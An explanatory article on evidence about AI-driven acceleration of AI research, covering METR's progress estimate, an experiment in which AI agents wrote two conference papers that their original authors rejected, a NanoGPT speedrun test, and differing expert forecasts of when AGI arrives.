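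If METR is right, Anthropic's August finding may already be out of date. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

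Some of Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and how its questions were framed. Even accurate answers wouldn't mean that the company was progressing 12 times faster. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole takes about half as long.

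### Two rejected papers

METR's estimate of a doubling covers well-defined tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could answer research questions with no score to improve. They used the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a certain type of model.

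An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own, but the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and one author called a central inference "a huge leap".

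A second program reviewed each draft and warned the agents about many of the faults that the authors later found. It never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, and they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. So even with an accurate list of their errors, they could fail to correct the most serious ones. It's unclear whether the reviewing program could recognise good work, since it might have rejected anything.

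Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew an AI had written what they were grading. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of the papers people submit, though these two weren't close to acceptance. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may not hold for long.

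The rejections are compatible with METR's finding. Kirgis and his co-authors say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving known scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could double the pace of progress even if they can't write a good paper.

Agents also struggle with some well-defined tasks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1% speedup costs people about $2,500 in labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave agents up to $10,000 per attempt, and that the best one, running Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that agents were better value than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. Kirgis and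 colleagues also mention a much larger automated search on the same problem, whose developers reported that it beat their human baseline.

### When experts expect AGI

Forecasts vary widely, partly because forecasters define the goal differently. In thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data and finds that AI could do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 was 2028 for a "weakly general" AI that passes a short list of tests, and 2032 for one that can also do tasks such as assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Their definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

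The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts about AI. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.
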